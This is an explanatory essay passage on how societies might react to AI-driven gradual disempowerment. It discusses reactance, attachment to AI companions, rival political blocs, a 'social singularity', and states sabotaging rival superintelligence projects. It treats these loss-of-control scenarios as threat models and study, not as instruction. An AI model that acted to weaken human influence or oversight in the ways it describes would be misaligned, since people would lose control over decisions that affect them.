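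| Refugees in Bangladesh | Gained work, or the same money without it | Work from income |
| Survey by Jacobs | Considered giving up work for a guaranteed income | Pay from other reasons for working, in people's own estimation |

None of these studies isolates the effect of losing influence. To do that, researchers would have to take away people's say in decisions without changing their jobs, incomes or standing, which no government would allow on a large scale.

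Hong Kong and Kuwait offer rough comparisons. In 2019, huge crowds in Hong Kong, then one of the richest cities in the world, protested against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. High rents and inequality added to their anger, but their main demands were about political and legal rights. In Kuwait, no mass protests followed when the emir suspended the elected parliament in May 2024 for up to four years. Many Kuwaitis were tired of parliamentary deadlock, and most working citizens were on the state's payroll.

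Comfort may help people accept a loss of influence when the loss seems tolerable and the same government pays their wages, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. In both places, people could also see exactly what was changing and who had decided it. Under gradual disempowerment, they might never have such a clear moment to object to.

### When people feel that a freedom is under threat

Jedlička expects some people to resist AI through reactance, the urge to restore a threatened freedom. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and evidence from experiments and ordinary life supports it. For example, after Miami banned phosphate detergents in the early 1970s, Michael Mazis and colleagues found that people there rated these detergents more highly than did people in Tampa, where shops still sold them.

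There is less evidence that AI provokes this reaction. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked 1,800 people in Britain whether a form of political outreach threatened their freedom to choose. About half of them considered outreach by AI. The average answer across the whole sample was 3.23 on a seven-point scale, slightly below the midpoint. The same people scored 5.07 on a measure of concern about AI, which included job losses and losing control over their lives. They were worried about AI in general but mostly didn't feel that this use of it was coercive. The overall average can't show how much difference AI made, because it includes people who didn't consider outreach by AI.

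Reactance also depends on people noticing a restriction. An employee will notice if software does not allow her to leave her desk, but she may not notice if it makes a decision for her a little faster each year until nobody asks for her opinion. Convenient systems are therefore less likely to provoke resistance than intrusive ones, even if people have equally little control over both.

The same urge could lead people to defend AI. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, and many users complained that they had lost something they valued. The company restored the model for paying customers within days. A government that tried to ban AI companions might provoke a similar but larger response.

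Jedlička thinks attachment to AI could weaken resistance. He cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with home robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for security when separated from their mothers. He infers, plausibly, that children might bond more strongly with robots that talk, but acknowledges there is no conclusive evidence yet on whether such relationships replace human ones in the long run. If they did, some people would see restrictions on AI as an attack on a friend.

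### Rival blocs and the social singularity

Jedlička imagines these opposing reactions producing two political blocs. "AI-loyalists" would include AI companies, their employees and suppliers, and others whose living depends on the technology. "Anti-AI radicals" would be people who had lost jobs or autonomy and received too little in return. Each bloc would define itself partly by its opposition to the other, as political parties often do.

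The material interests behind such blocs already exist. American electricians want to build data centres, while nurses' unions support a moratorium. But opposing interests don't automatically produce lasting blocs. In March 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI was not yet a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, and surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why. The American elections that November made AI more prominent, but many voters still cared more about the cost of living. Most people are both users of AI and possible victims of it, so they may not fit into either bloc.

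Jedlička's most original idea is the social singularity. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so quickly that it transforms society. Most accounts put the technological breakthrough first and the social upheaval afterwards. Jedlička points out that the upheaval could come first, because people may act on the expectation of a breakthrough long before it arrives. Fear of the breakthrough could even lead them to prevent it. Ordinary protest or slow regulation would not count as a social singularity unless it changed AI's course.

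Governments might be the first to respond with sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country would try to stop a rival from building an AI far better than people at nearly everything, and might sabotage the project with anything from a cyberattack to a strike on a data centre. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and say the leading AI powers are already in it.

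The historical examples are less conclusive. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't, so fear of a future weapon doesn't always lead to action. Even if it did, the conflict would be between governments. A rival's missiles could destroy a country's data centres without giving ordinary people any say over what either government built next.

There is good evidence for the first part of Jedlička's idea, that expectations about AI affect people before the technology does. The European surveys show this in attitudes to democracy. The second part, that such expectations can cause a break in AI's development, doesn't yet have good evidence behind it. Voters who blocked data centres were mostly worried about electricity, water and noise, and OpenAI paused training in 2026 after accidents that had already happened. Jedlička also gives no measurable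 threshold for a social singularity, so people could easily apply the term afterwards to any large response.

### Unrest without control

Unrest could begin with little warning, because small differences in people's willingness to protest first can determine whether a crowd forms. Its outcome depends on who can organise, who commands the security forces, and whether anyone still needs the crowd's cooperation.

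The Arab uprisings of 2011 show how widely the results of revolt can vary. They began in Tunisia, where youth unemployment was high, and spread to countries with similar grievances. Tunisians removed their president and built a democracy, but in 2021 a later president suspended parliament and took most of its powers for himself. Egyptians also removed their president and held free elections, but the army overthrew the new president a year after he took office. In Libya, rebels defeated the old regime with foreign help, but the country later split between rival governments and armed groups.

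In Austria, unrest made it easier for the government to remove what influence workers had left. In February 1934, two years after the researchers finished their work in Marienthal, armed Social Democrats fought the police and army for several days. Their leaders called a general strike, but most workers didn't join, and the trains kept running. High unemployment had made many who still had jobs afraid of losing them. The government won, executed nine of the fighters, and banned the party and its unions.

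Hong Kong's protesters had more success at first, but they ended up with much less influence than they started with. The government withdrew the extradition bill in September 2019. The following year Beijing imposed a national security law, under which the authorities arrested many opposition leaders. In 2021 Beijing changed the electoral system so that voters directly chose only 20 of 90 legislators, compared with 35 of 70 before.

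Mass movements can still win. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that more people are willing to join a peaceful campaign, and that a large, varied crowd is more likely to persuade soldiers, officials and business leaders to change sides. Some of the difference may be because people turn to violence where peaceful protest has little chance.

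That record is encouraging for people with political grievances, but it may overstate how much control they regain. Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as successful if it met its stated aim, usually within a year of its peak. By that standard, Egyptians succeeded when they forced out their president in 2011, even though the army was back in charge two years later. A movement against displacement would need something more lasting than a resignation, such as a right to refuse automated decisions and a way to enforce it.

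Automation could also make such victories less likely, since a government with autonomous weapons would need fewer soldiers who might change sides, and so would have less reason to share power. Unrest could speed this up, because governments may respond by buying more automated technology, as Chinese police did with facial recognition.
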